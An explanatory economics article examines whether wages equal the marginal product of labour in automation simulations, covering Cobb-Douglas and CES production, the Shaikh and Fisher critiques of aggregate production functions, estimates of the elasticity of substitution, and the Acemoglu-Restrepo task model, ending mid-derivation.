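# Do wages equal the marginal product of labour under automation? Cobb-Douglas production and competitive factor pricing in macroeconomic simulations

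## What does it mean for wages to equal the marginal product of labour?

Macroeconomic simulations are computer models of a whole economy that economists use to study how output, wages and wealth might change over years or decades, and increasingly how machines and AI will affect pay. Every such model needs a rule for setting wages. A very common one sets the wage equal to the *marginal product of labour*, which is the extra output the economy would get from a little more labour with other inputs unchanged. Modellers often combine this rule with the Cobb-Douglas function, a formula for output under which labour receives the same fraction of total income however much capital the economy accumulates. The rule and the formula rest on different assumptions, and automation can invalidate one without invalidating the other. Because they so often appear together, it is easy to attribute the consequences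 of one to the other.

### From inputs to output

A *production function* is a formula that gives total output Y from the quantities of inputs. With two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L (workers or hours of work), economists write Y = F(K, L). The Cobb-Douglas version is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where A stands for overall productivity and α is a number between 0 and 1. The name comes from Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who fitted the function to data in 1928, although Humphrey (1997), in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*, credits Johann von Thünen and Knut Wicksell with finding it long before them.

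Whatever the shape of F, modellers usually assume diminishing marginal products. If the number of machines stays fixed, each additional worker adds to output, but less than the worker before. They also usually assume *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Robert Solow (1956) remarked in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, on which much later growth modelling builds, that assuming constant returns amounts to assuming that production needs no scarce resource whose supply cannot be increased, such as land.

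### Why a competitive firm pays the marginal product

Take a firm that sells its output at a price of 1 per unit, so that output and revenue are the same number. It hires labour at the wage w and rents capital at the *rental rate* R, the price of using one unit of capital for one period. The firm is small, and nothing it does moves either price. Its profit is

F(K, L) − wL − RK

Suppose another hour of work would add 1.5 units of output and costs 1.3. Hiring for that hour raises profit by 0.2, so the firm does it. The next hour adds a little less, because marginal products diminish, and the firm stops hiring when the last hour adds exactly what it costs. The same reasoning applies to renting machines. In calculus, the firm sets the derivative of profit with respect to each input to zero, which gives

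w = ∂F/∂L  and  R = ∂F/∂K

Philip Wicksteed gave an early mathematical statement of the idea that wages equal the marginal product of labour in 1894. He wrote in *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* that an employer takes on more men until the last one only just earns his wage. He conceded that this looks like a truism, but thought it worth writing down because economists tended to assume it in one sentence and contradict it in the next.

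The derivation did not use the Cobb-Douglas formula. Daron Acemoglu's lecture notes *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024) carry it out for any smooth production function with diminishing marginal products. The substantive assumption in those notes is that the firm takes w and R as given, which economists call *competitive factor pricing*. An employer big enough that extra hiring raises the wages of its existing workers would stop hiring sooner and pay less than the marginal product (the ratio between the two is the *markdown*). Power over customers causes a similar problem. Solow warned that when firms can influence the price of what they sell, the derivatives of an economy-wide production function are no longer the quantities to which individual firms respond, and he left this as a difficult problem for later work.

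The condition w = ∂F/∂L gives the amount of labour that firms want at each wage, so it can't determine the wage until something else determines L. HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* emphasises that supply and demand determine the wage and the quantity of labour simultaneously. Growth models usually make the simplifying assumption that everyone available works, whatever the wage. L is then known, and the wage adjusts until firms want exactly that much labour.

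Requiring the production function to be smooth is also a real restriction. Suppose every delivery needs exactly one driver and one truck. If there are more drivers than trucks, an extra driver adds no output, and competition drives the wage to zero. If there are more trucks than drivers, the drivers receive the whole value of output. Solow showed that when the numbers are equal, any division of the proceeds is consistent with competition, because the production function has a corner at that point and the marginal product of labour has no single value. Simulations avoid this problem by using functions in which firms can always substitute a little capital for a little labour.

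### What the Cobb-Douglas formula adds

Differentiating the Cobb-Douglas function with respect to L gives (1−α) A K^α L^(−α). The part after (1−α) is just output divided by labour, so the wage rule becomes

w = (1−α) Y/L

and the same steps for capital give R = αY/K. Multiply the wage by the number of workers and divide by output, and the *labour share*, wL/Y, comes out as 1−α. Neither K, nor L, nor A appears in it. As del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) put it in *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, the exponents dictate the income shares by construction. Economists often choose α = 1/3 because capital's share of national income has been roughly a third. Acemoglu's notes give that reason, and add that the capital share has in fact been rising for about thirty years.

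For example, let α = 1/3, A = 1, K = 8 and L = 1. Output is the cube root of 8, which is 2. The wage is two thirds of that, 1.33, and the rental rate is 0.083 for each of the 8 units of capital. Adding 1% more labour raises output from 2 to about 2.0133, or 1.33 per unit of labour added, which matches the wage. This marginal product is well below the average output per unit of labour, which is 2. If firms were paying only 1.20, they would want about 37% more labour than is available, and their competition for workers would bid the wage back up.

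Doubling the capital stock to 16 raises output to 2.52 and the wage to 1.68. Both rise by 26%, so labour's share is still two thirds. The table compares this with another function that Solow worked through, with its one free parameter set to 1 here for simplicity.

| Production function | K | L | Output Y | Wage w | Capital income RK | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K^(1/3) L^(2/3) | 8 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2/3 |
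| K^(1/3) L^(2/3) | 16 | 1 | 2.52 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 2/3 |
| (√K + √L)² | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| (√K + √L)² | 4 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1/3 |

The wage equals the marginal product of labour in all four rows. Under the square-root function, however, more capital raises the wage but reduces labour's share of income from a half to a third. Solow found that in long-run growth under this function, labour's share depends on how much people save and how fast the workforce grows. When people save more, labour ends up with a smaller share of income, which cannot happen under Cobb-Douglas.

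The difference comes from the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how strongly firms shift between two inputs when their relative price changes. Dividing the two Cobb-Douglas price equations gives w/R = ((1−α)/α) × K/L. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms use 10% more capital per worker, so σ is 1. The higher relative wage and the lower relative quantity of labour cancel, so labour's share of income stays the same. In the square-root function σ is 2, so firms respond to the same 10% increase by using about 21% more capital per worker, and labour's share falls. When σ is below 1, firms increase capital per worker by less than 10%, and labour's share rises as capital becomes abundant. Both functions are *CES* ("constant elasticity of substitution") *functions*, and Cobb-Douglas is the one with σ equal to 1.

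### Why the two payments use up all of output

If every worker gets labour's marginal product and every machine owner gets capital's, it is not obvious that the bills add up to what the economy has produced. They could exceed it, or leave something over. In the example they match: 1.33 for labour plus 0.67 for capital is 2. The general reason is a result known as Euler's theorem. Constant returns to scale mean that for any multiple λ,

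F(λK, λL) = λ F(K, L)

Differentiate both sides with respect to λ and then set λ = 1. The result is

(∂F/∂K) K + (∂F/∂L) L = F(K, L)

Competition makes the marginal products of capital and labour equal to R and w, so RK + wL = Y. Firms make no profit beyond the rental income of capital, so a modeller does not need to specify who owns the firms.

This too holds without Cobb-Douglas, as the square-root rows of the table show (2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 6 = 9), but it depends on constant returns to scale. If F(λK, λL) = λ^1.2 F(K, L), doubling all inputs would more than double output. Paying every unit of capital and labour its marginal product would then take 120% of output, which no economy could do.

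The American economist John Bates Clark asserted the adding-up result in words, and Wicksteed proved it. According to HET Website, a reviewer, A. W. Flux, noticed that the proof was an application of Euler's theorem. Some critics had objected that separating the contributions of different inputs was impossible and would count the same output twice. *Economic essays*, a volume in Clark's honour, credits Wicksteed and Charles Cobb with disproving this, provided that output grows in proportion to inputs. Wicksteed later added a note saying he was unhappy with relying on that condition, but he did not withdraw the conclusion.

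In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), Clark argued that under free competition wages tend to equal the part of the product traceable to labour itself, and that the market thereby gives each person "what he has specifically produced". The equations do not support this moral reading. When capital doubled in the example, the marginal product of labour rose from 1.33 to 1.68 although the worker did nothing differently. The marginal product depends on the whole arrangement of workers and machines, so calling it the worker's own creation requires a further argument. Clark also defined his wage standard for what he called a static state, in which the quantities of labour and capital stay constant and improvements in production stop. He thought actual wages tended towards that standard at any moment, but automation is itself an improvement in production, which the static state excludes.

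### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of pay under automation tend to run together three statements:

1. The wage equals the marginal product of labour.
2. Labour's share of income is constant.
3. Wages rise with productivity.

A piece of accounting shows how they relate. By definition, the wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker:

w = (wL/Y) × (Y/L)

That is true in any economy, whether or not it is competitive. If labour's share is constant, the wage must grow at the same rate as output per worker, which is what people usually mean by productivity. Trevor Swan (1956), who built much the same model as Solow in the same year, described a benign case in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation*. A thrift campaign doubles the saving rate from 5% to 10%, the capital stock grows, and output per head and the wage rise in the same proportion. Swan's model has competition and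 a Cobb-Douglas function, so all three statements hold at once, and a reader who has seen only models of this kind could easily mistake them for one statement.

With the square-root function, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, but it rises only from 2 to 3 when output per worker rises from 4 to 9. In the Cobb-Douglas example with K = 8 and A = 1, if a new technology raises α from 1/3 to 0.7, output more than doubles, from 2 to 4.29, but labour's share drops to 0.3 and the wage falls from 1.33 to 1.29. Firms are as competitive as before, and the wage still equals the marginal product of labour. The size of the change depends on the units used to measure capital, so the example shows only that wages can fall. A constant labour share therefore requires a constant α as well as the Cobb-Douglas form. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, gets a falling labour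 share from a CES function in which labour and capital earn their marginal products and the capital share rises as machines take over a larger fraction of tasks.

A steady labour share and wages that rise with output per worker also do not show that workers are paid their marginal product. Suppose that all employers have enough power to pay only 80% of the marginal product, in an economy with a Cobb-Douglas production function and α = 1/3. Labour's share is then 0.8 × 2/3, or about 53%, every year, and wages still grow as fast as output per worker.

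### Where the rule sits in a simulation

Solow described how one period of such a model leads to the next, and simulations still follow the same order. In the example, suppose people save 25% of their income and 5% of capital wears out each period.

1. Inputs: the period begins with K = 8, inherited from the past, and L = 1.
2. Output: the production function gives Y = 2.
3. Factor prices: the marginal products give w = 1.33 and R = 0.083.
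4. Incomes: workers receive 1.33 in total and owners of capital 0.67.
5. Saving: a quarter of the combined income of 2 is 0.5, which pays for new capital.
6. Next period's capital: 8, minus 0.4 for wear, plus 0.5, makes 8.1.

The next round starts with a capital stock of 8.1 and produces a wage of 1.339. After enough rounds, the capital stock settles at about 11.2 and the wage at 1.49, because saving then just replaces the capital that wears out.

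Recent automation models keep most of these steps and change some. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes runs with a fixed saving rate of 2% and depreciation of 1%. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) has a competitive Cobb-Douglas firm and defines the return on productive capital as its marginal product minus depreciation, which in the example would be 0.083 − 0.05, or about 3.3%. *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time* (2025) combines households that differ in wealth and earnings with a firm that has a general constant-returns technology, so its pricing step does not need Cobb-Douglas either. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) drops the saving step and lets the capital stock respond to technology without tracing its path over time.

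How much the wage rule matters to the rest of the simulation depends on the saving step. In Solow's version everyone saves the same fraction of income, and next period's capital is

K(t+1) = s F(K(t), L(t)) + (1−δ) K(t)

where s is the saving rate and δ the rate of wear. The wage does not appear. A modeller could cut pay to half the marginal product, hand the difference to the owners of capital, and get the same path of output to the last decimal. The wage in such a model is a readout, and a wrong wage rule misstates who gets what without disturbing anything else.

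That changes when saving depends on the type of income. In Wossnig's simulation, people spend most of their labour income and save most of their capital income, so a shift of income from wages to capital speeds up the accumulation of machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes competitive pricing throughout and tracks workers' saving separately from saving out of capital and AI income, to find when an automated economy could keep financing its growth without workers' savings. In models like these, an error in the wage rule changes the next period's capital stock and, through it, every later wage.

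## Does the close fit of Cobb-Douglas to past data show that workers were paid their marginal product?

Economists have fitted the Cobb-Douglas function to records of output, capital and employment for almost a century. It usually fits closely, with an exponent on labour near labour's share of income. This is what should happen if employers pay the marginal product, but economies in which employers pay something else can produce the same match, provided that income shares stay fairly steady.

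### What Cobb and Douglas estimated

By 1927 the economist Paul Douglas had assembled three series for US manufacturing from 1899 to 1922: the number of workers, the value of fixed capital at constant prices, and an index of production. Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalled plotting them on logarithmic paper. Capital had grown fastest and labour slowest, and the output line lay a quarter to a third of the way from the labour line to the capital line. Charles Cobb, a mathematician at Amherst College, suggested the formula. Others had written it down before, but according to Biddle (2012), in *Retrospectives*, Cobb and Douglas's 1928 paper was new in using it for statistical estimation.

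Cobb and Douglas chose the exponents that brought calculated output as close as possible to actual output. The labour exponent was about 0.75, meaning that 1% more labour with the same capital would raise output by about 0.75%. Because they had assumed constant returns to scale, capital's exponent had to be about 0.25.

National Bureau of Economic Research income studies put labour's share of value added in manufacturing at 74.1% for 1909–19, almost exactly the 75% that Douglas's estimate implied under competitive pay. Douglas had used no wage data and the Bureau had used no production function, so he seemed to have two independent measurements of the same thing. The agreement made a lasting impression. Felipe and Adams (2005), in *“A Theory of Production”: The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function*, quote Robert Solow's remark that nobody would still be discussing the aggregate function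 if Douglas had found labour's share to be 25% and capital's 75%.

The first audience was hostile, and by Douglas's account nobody praised the paper. He continued the work for two decades and collected about 3,500 observations from the United States and other countries, most of them on individual industries. When he stopped assuming constant returns and estimated both exponents freely, they still summed to about 1, with labour's at roughly 0.65. The Bureau had meanwhile revised labour's share down to about 65%, so labour's exponent still matched its share.

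Early evidence suggested that the estimated exponent depended on the years included. Handsaker and Douglas (1937), in *The Theory of Marginal Productivity Tested by Data for Manufacturing*, noted that exponents of 2/3 for labour and 1/3 for capital gave results closer to actual production for 1899–1916. Leaving out the last six years of data moved the best value for labour from 3/4 to 2/3.

### How an accounting identity produces the same formula

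Statisticians who compile national accounts divide the value of output into pay and everything else. Let w be the average wage, and define R as everything else divided by the capital stock. Then

Y = wL + RK

holds by definition. The same equation appeared earlier as a consequence of competition and constant returns, with R as the market price of renting a machine. In the accounts, R is simply whatever number makes the sum come out right, and it includes any monopoly profit.

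Now let everything change over time. Total pay grows at the growth rate of w plus the growth rate of L, and capital income grows at the rate of R plus the rate of K. Weight each by its share of output, writing g for a growth rate and θ for labour's share:

g(Y) = θ [g(w) + g(L)] + (1−θ) [g(R) + g(K)]

Suppose that θ stays constant. Adding up the growth rates over time, which is what integration does, gives

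Y = B w^θ R^(1−θ) × L^θ K^(1−θ)

where B is a constant. Call everything before the multiplication sign A, and the result is Y = A K^(1−θ) L^θ. This is a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour's exponent equals labour's share, and the only assumption behind it is that the share was constant.

Labour's share could stay constant for many reasons. Felipe and McCombie (2010), in *On Accounting Identities, Simulation Experiments and Aggregate Production Functions*, use the example of firms that set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their labour costs. If every firm adds a third, labour's share is 75% whatever the technology, and an economist who followed Douglas's reasoning would mistake the result of this pricing rule for a law of production.

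A regression also requires an assumption about the path of A, which the economist cannot observe. The usual assumption is that A grows at a constant rate. By the identity, A moves with w^θ R^(1−θ), so this assumption works if wages grow steadily and the profit rate has no trend. When wages and the profit rate fluctuate irregularly, a regression with a simple trend can fail to recover the Cobb-Douglas form, even though the identity guarantees that it holds.

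Comparisons across industries or firms in a single year have the same problem. If all firms face similar wages and profit rates, their data lie close to Y = wL + RK with the same w and R. Henry Phelps Brown wrote in 1957 that the exponent and labour's share "will be only two sides of the same penny". Herbert Simon later calculated that a Cobb-Douglas curve would miss such data by less than 5% on average for realistic differences in capital per worker.

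### Shaikh's HUMBUG data and Solow's reply

The dispute became heated over an article Solow published in 1957, a year after his growth model. Solow assumed that capital and labour earned their marginal products. He then used US data for 1909–49 to calculate the growth of A as the growth of output per worker minus capital's share times the growth of capital per worker. Finally, he divided output per worker by A and fitted a curve to the result. With later corrections to the data, the Cobb-Douglas version accounts for 97.7% of the variation and gives capital an exponent of 0.353, close to capital's average share of 0.341.

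This procedure can't detect underpayment. In the economy described earlier, technology gives capital an exponent of 1/3, but employers pay workers only 80% of their marginal product, so capital's recorded share is 47%. If the capital stock doubles while technology and the workforce stay the same, output rises by 26%. The procedure weights capital's growth by its 47% share, which implies a 38% rise in output, so it shows productivity falling by about 9%. After we remove this spurious decline, an exponent of 0.47 fits the data perfectly. It matches capital's share, as marginal-product theory predicts, even though workers are paid less than their marginal product.

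Anwar Shaikh made the same point in 1974 with invented data on output and capital per worker, which spelled the word HUMBUG when plotted. He combined these data with the US profit shares Solow had used and followed Solow's steps. Felipe and McCombie (2025) report in *The Aggregate Production Function* that Shaikh obtained a capital exponent of 0.34 and a correlation of 0.996.

Solow replied in one page that he had never offered the exercise as a test of whether pay equals marginal product, since it assumed that it does. Its purpose was to measure technical change. He then fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to the HUMBUG data, using a straight-line trend in place of the calculated series for A. The equation accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation, which Solow took as evidence against the criticism.

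Felipe and McCombie ran the same regression on Solow's own US data, which Solow had not reported doing. The time trend accounted for nearly all of the fit, and the coefficient on capital per worker was −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Solow's test therefore rejects Cobb-Douglas for the real economy as well as for the invented one. This result also shows that the algebra doesn't guarantee a successful Cobb-Douglas regression. But when factor shares are steady, an economist who is free to choose a more complicated trend can nearly always get the function to fit, so a good fit is not much of a test.

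Felipe and McCombie go further, arguing that more flexible functions such as CES are also rewritings of the identity, so estimates based on money values provide no information about technology. The economist Jonathan Temple thought that the argument deserved to be better known but that they had exaggerated its scope. In their rejoinder, Felipe and McCombie stood by it in full, though they accept that the problem disappears when output is a count of identical goods and the inputs are also physical counts. Economy-wide data never meet these conditions. Even the production index that Cobb and Douglas described as physical combined different goods using 1909 prices.

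The close fit does not show that workers were paid their marginal product because, as Solow conceded, an exercise that assumes marginal-product pay cannot also confirm it. This holds even though Temple may be right that some regressions on money values are informative.

### Fisher's simulated economies

In *Aggregate production functions and the explanation of wages* (1970; published in a journal in 1971), Franklin Fisher built artificial economies whose technology he knew and tested how well an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function would predict their wages. He deliberately broke the conditions under which the production functions of separate firms combine exactly into one aggregate function. His earlier work had shown that these conditions are extreme. With capital fixed in place, for example, all firms must have the same technology except for the efficiency of their capital.

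Each economy had two, four or eight firms and ran for 20 periods. Every firm had its own Cobb-Douglas function, with labour exponents spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.8 in some runs and between 0.6 and 0.9 in others. Capital could not move between firms, but workers moved until the marginal product of labour, and hence the wage, was the same everywhere. Fisher then added up output and labour and built an index of total capital that weighted each firm's machines by their average rental. He fitted a single Cobb-Douglas function to these totals and compared the wage it implied with the actual wage.

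Fredholm (2009), in *Production Functions Behaving Badly*, rebuilt the experiment and reprinted Fisher's results. The settings Fredholm lists multiply out to 990 runs, and the counts in Fisher's results add up to 989. (Felipe and McCombie's 2010 chapter gives 830.) Grouped by how much labour's share moved during a run, the original results are:

| Standard deviation of labour's share (percentage points) | Runs | Wage error under 1% | Wage error 1–5% | Wage error over 5% |
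|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 467 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 174 | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| 1 to 2 | 181 | 2% | 77% | 22% |
| 2 to 3 | 71 | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| Over 3 | 96 | 0% | 35% | 65% |

The aggregate function predicted wages very well when labour's share barely moved, even though no such function existed in these economies. Fisher had not expected this, and he concluded that the usual explanation reverses cause and effect. In his view, an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function works because labour's share is roughly constant, and the constant share need not come from an aggregate Cobb-Douglas technology. Fredholm's reconstruction showed the same pattern, though its counts differed somewhat, partly because the model contains random shocks.

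Felipe and McCombie point out that the firms in Fisher's simulations all had Cobb-Douglas functions, so each had a constant labour share, and averaging over firms kept the aggregate share fairly steady. They concede that someone could therefore call the aggregate function a reasonable approximation to the underlying technology. Every simulated firm also paid workers their marginal product, so Fisher's results are evidence against the aggregate function but not against the claim that wages equal the marginal product.

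Two other simulations reviewed in the same chapter do bear on the wage rule. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) modelled firms that each know one technique, with fixed proportions of labour and machines, and look for a better one only when their profit rate drops below 16%. These firms don't maximise profit, and the economy has no production function. Cobb-Douglas functions fitted to its output often accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the capital exponent was usually close to capital's share.

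*Nonlinear Dynamics and Pseudo-Production Functions* (Shaikh, 2005) uses a model in which wage growth depends on the employment rate and on labour's existing share. Labour and machines again combine in fixed proportions, like one driver per truck, so a marginal product cannot set the wage. Labour's share settles at about 84%. The Cobb-Douglas function fitted extremely well, but only after Shaikh had searched for a suitable path of technical change.

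### The case for using the function anyway

Total output can follow a Cobb-Douglas function even when no individual firm's output does. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that this happens if every firm uses inputs in fixed proportions and firms follow a Pareto distribution (many small ones and a few very large ones). No single firm can replace workers with machines, but a change in wages affects which firms can operate profitably, so the economy as a whole substitutes one input for the other.

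Houthakker's result answers the complaint that the aggregate function has no foundation, though it has limits. The function in the result has diminishing returns to scale, so paying each input its marginal product does not use up all of output. The exponents also depend on the shape of the distribution of firms, so a new technology that changes the distribution can change the exponents.

Solow never claimed that the aggregate function was exact. He called it "either an illuminating parable, or else a mere device for handling data", to be dropped once it stopped giving good results. In 1977 he, Fisher and James Kearl repeated the simulations with CES firms. *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* (Felipe and McCombie, 2024) reports that the three found aggregate functions "simply too useful to pass up" for many problems, but advised handling them with care.

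Someone forecasting next year's wage in an economy with steady factor shares can reasonably use the formula without asking why it works, since errors below 1% are small by the standards of economic forecasting. But the formula's accuracy does not prove how employers set pay.

### Why economists disputed the measurement of capital

The aggregate function also needs a single number for K. In the 1950s Joan Robinson, an economist at Cambridge in England, asked what units that number was in. Trucks, looms and office buildings have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up their prices. But the price of a machine depends partly on the profit rate, because its makers and buyers both require a return. Robinson argued that a theory cannot use K to explain the profit rate if K itself depends on that rate.

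Her side later showed that the same technique can be the most profitable at both low and high profit rates, while a different technique is the most profitable at rates in between. Cheaper capital then does not always lead to more capital per worker, although the aggregate function requires that it does. Paul Samuelson, who had defended the function alongside Solow, conceded the theoretical point in 1966. Other defenders replied that such cases were rare in practice.

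Fisher thought Robinson was wrong to single out capital, because adding up different kinds of labour or output raises similar problems. He also pointed out that one could still consider the marginal product of a particular kind of machine when aggregation failed. The same holds for labour. A bakery can work out what another baker would add with the ovens it already has, whether or not economists can combine all the nation's ovens and computers into a single capital stock, K. The dispute therefore weakens the aggregate formula for the wage much more than it weakens the idea that competitive firms hire until the last worker adds just enough revenue to cover the wage.

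In a study of firms described in Felipe and McCombie's 2024 paper, Daniel Wilson tested the conditions for treating all capital as a single stock and rejected them. He found that software tended to save labour, while trucks and general-purpose machinery tended to make labour more productive. This difference matters for automation because a model with a single capital stock, K, gives a dollar of either kind of capital the same effect on wages.

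### From stable shares to automation

Keynes called the steadiness of labour's share between the 1910s and the 1930s "a bit of a miracle", as quoted in a review of the subject by Karabarbounis. The early estimates came from that era, and labour's share has fallen since. An exponent estimated while the share was steady largely reflects the share itself. A modeller who uses that exponent to simulate automation therefore assumes that labour will keep its old share, which is one of the outcomes the simulation was meant to predict.

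A continued good fit would not be reassuring either, because the function can keep tracking output after it has stopped being a good guide to pay. In *Why do Aggregate Production Functions Work?*, Felipe and Holz (2001) found in simulations that the Cobb-Douglas form still fits when income shares move by fairly large amounts, and that it usually fails because wages and profit rates grow unevenly. Fredholm replaced Fisher's firms with CES firms whose elasticity of substitution was between 0.2 and 0.8, and an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function still achieved a correlation above 0.90 in 81% of 3,200 runs.

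The earlier example, in which a new technology raises α from 1/3 to 0.7, shows how large the error can be. A function fitted to the years before the change would fit those years exactly. Afterwards it would still predict a wage of two thirds of output, or 2.86, when the actual wage is 1.29.

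## What happens to the wage when automation moves tasks from workers to machines?

In that example, α rose from 1/3 to 0.7 by assumption. The formula does not explain why a new technology would change α, and many simulations keep it fixed and represent automation as better or cheaper capital. Other models divide production into tasks, some of which machines take over from workers. Workers earn their marginal product in both kinds of model, but the wage can rise in one and fall in the other.

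### Automation as better capital

Write A_K for the quality of capital, so that firms produce with A_K K units of effective capital. A robot that becomes twice as fast counts as two of the old robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, list several economists who have modelled automation this way, including William Nordhaus, and work out what it implies for pay. With constant returns to scale, competitive pay, and fixed quantities of machines and workers,

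d ln w / d ln A_K = s_K / σ

where s_K is capital's share of income. In words, capital that is 1% better raises the wage by s_K/σ percent.

Two conditions produce this formula. Let r be the price of one unit of effective capital.

1. Competition keeps the cost of producing a unit of output equal to its price, which is 1. If the wage rises, r must fall by enough to offset it, so (1−s_K) times the growth of w plus s_K times the growth of r equals zero.
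2. By the definition of σ, 1% more effective capital per worker raises the ratio w/r by 1/σ percent.

Solving the two equations for the growth of w gives s_K/σ. Since s_K and σ are both positive, better capital always raises the wage. Under constant returns, the marginal product of labour depends only on effective capital per worker. Giving every worker more capital therefore raises the marginal product of labour, just as having fewer workers on the same machines would, because labour has a diminishing marginal product.

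Output rises by s_K percent whatever σ is. Labour's share therefore changes by s_K(1/σ − 1) percent, which is negative only if σ exceeds 1. With a capital share of one third, capital that is 1% better has these effects:

| σ | Output | Wage | Labour's share (% of its old level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.33% | +1.11% | +0.78% |
| 0.5 | +0.33% | +0.67% | +0.33% |
| 0.9 | +0.33% | +0.37% | +0.04% |
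| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | +0.33% | +0.33% | 0 |
| 1.25 | +0.33% | +0.27% | −0.07% |

### How large is σ?

Economists have proposed every value in the table. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. If each study counts equally, the average is 0.9, close enough to 1 for Cobb-Douglas to look reasonable. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish large, statistically significant elasticities. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. It falls to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, when more weight is also given to studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use the return on capital as well as wages.

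More recent estimates of σ are mostly below 1. *OECD labour share trends* (Del Río and Rebelo, 2025) finds σ below 1 in most of the 29 countries it examines. Its survey of earlier estimates includes a well-known exception, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's 2014 estimate of 1.25 from 59 countries. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI automation, bases its substitution parameter on long-run estimates between 0.45 and 0.87.

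Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers looked at changes in the price of labour or the price of capital. Using the same collection of studies, Ruzic (2023), in *Factor-Biased Outsourcing*, calculated an average σ of 0.85 for changes in the price of labour and 0.45 for changes in the price of capital. Ruzic attributes the difference to outsourcing. When wages rise, a firm can dismiss its cleaner and hire a cleaning company, which raises its capital per worker even though it has bought no machines. Ruzic (2026), in *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, reports the same asymmetry in US data for 1963–2016. The lower figure is more relevant to automation that arrives as cheaper machines, because it changes the price of capital.

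The type of capital also matters. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Aum and Shin, 2024) uses data from Korean firms to estimate an elasticity of substitution with labour of 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) finds a similar split in Europe, where computing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software, substitute for labour, while traditional capital complements it. Its combined σ is below 1 but rising, whereas the 2024 draft put it above 1, so the aggregate figure depends on the details of estimation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues doubt that an aggregate σ is much use for predicting the effects of AI, because the capital stock mixes too many kinds of machine.

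These studies typically infer σ from how firms respond to wages and rental rates, assuming that both equal marginal products. They cannot test that assumption, and Felipe and McCombie's objection to fitting production functions to money values also applies to these studies.

A low σ also complicates the idea, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to James Bessen, that automation makes workers themselves more productive. If A_L is the productivity of labour, the wage rises by 1 − s_K/σ percent for each 1% increase in A_L. The wage falls if σ is smaller than capital's share of income, because output is then so hard to expand without more machines that firms need fewer hours of the improved labour. In 2018 Acemoglu and Restrepo dismissed this case as unrealistic because they took σ to be between 0.5 and 1. With a capital share of one third and a σ of 0.3, the value Gechert and colleagues prefer,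 the wage would fall by about 0.1% for each 1% increase in A_L.

### What fixed exponents rule out

Putting the quality of capital into the Cobb-Douglas function gives

Y = A (A_K K)^α L^(1−α)

The term A_K^α can move to the front and merge with A, so better machines are indistinguishable from a general rise in productivity. Automation in such a model can raise A, A_K or K, and any of these increases raises the wage and leaves labour's share at 1−α. If α is 1/3, doubling either the quality of machines or their number raises both output and the wage by 26%.

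A simulation of this kind may forecast that AI will raise wages by 26%. The size of the increase may depend on carefully chosen data, but as long as the workforce stays the same size, no assumption about how good machines become could have produced a lower wage or a smaller labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo regard the prediction that automation never lowers wages as inconsistent with their evidence on industrial robots. They argue that the error lies in describing automation only as an improvement in the capital that workers use, when a welding robot, for example, also takes over tasks that welders did.

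### Dividing production into tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo's alternative builds on Joseph Zeira's 1998 article *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* and later work. Production requires a range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Machines can do the tasks from 0 up to I, so I is the automated task share, and only people can do the rest. Within a task that machines can do, capital and labour are perfect substitutes:

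y(i) = η(i) k(i) + γ(i) l(i)

Here η(i) is the output of one machine in task i, and γ(i) is the output of one worker. Perfect substitution applies only to narrowly defined tasks. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023) gives the examples of welding car parts and of receiving and dispatching sales orders, where a machine or program can do practically the same thing as a person.

Firms use machines for a task only if they cost less than workers. A worker costs w and produces γ(i) units of task i, while a machine costs R and produces η(i), so the cost per unit is w/γ(i) with workers and R/η(i) with machines. The model assumes that machines are cheaper for every task up to I. Otherwise, firms would leave some of those tasks to workers, and inventing a machine for one more task would change nothing.

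The tasks then have to combine into output. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow any elasticity of substitution between tasks, but the case where it equals 1 leads back to Cobb-Douglas. In that case the logarithm of output is the average of the logarithms of all the task quantities:

ln Y = ∫₀¹ ln y(i) di

Percentage increases in any two tasks are then equally valuable, so it pays to spread machines evenly over the automated tasks and workers evenly over the others. Each automated task gets K/I machines and each remaining task gets L/(1−I) workers. Substituting these quantities into the integral and undoing the logarithm gives

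Y = B (K/I)^I (L/(1−I))^(1−I)

where ln B adds up ln η(i) over the automated tasks and ln γ(i) over the human ones. (The footnote in the working paper attaches γ to the automated tasks and η to the human ones, which contradicts its own definitions.)

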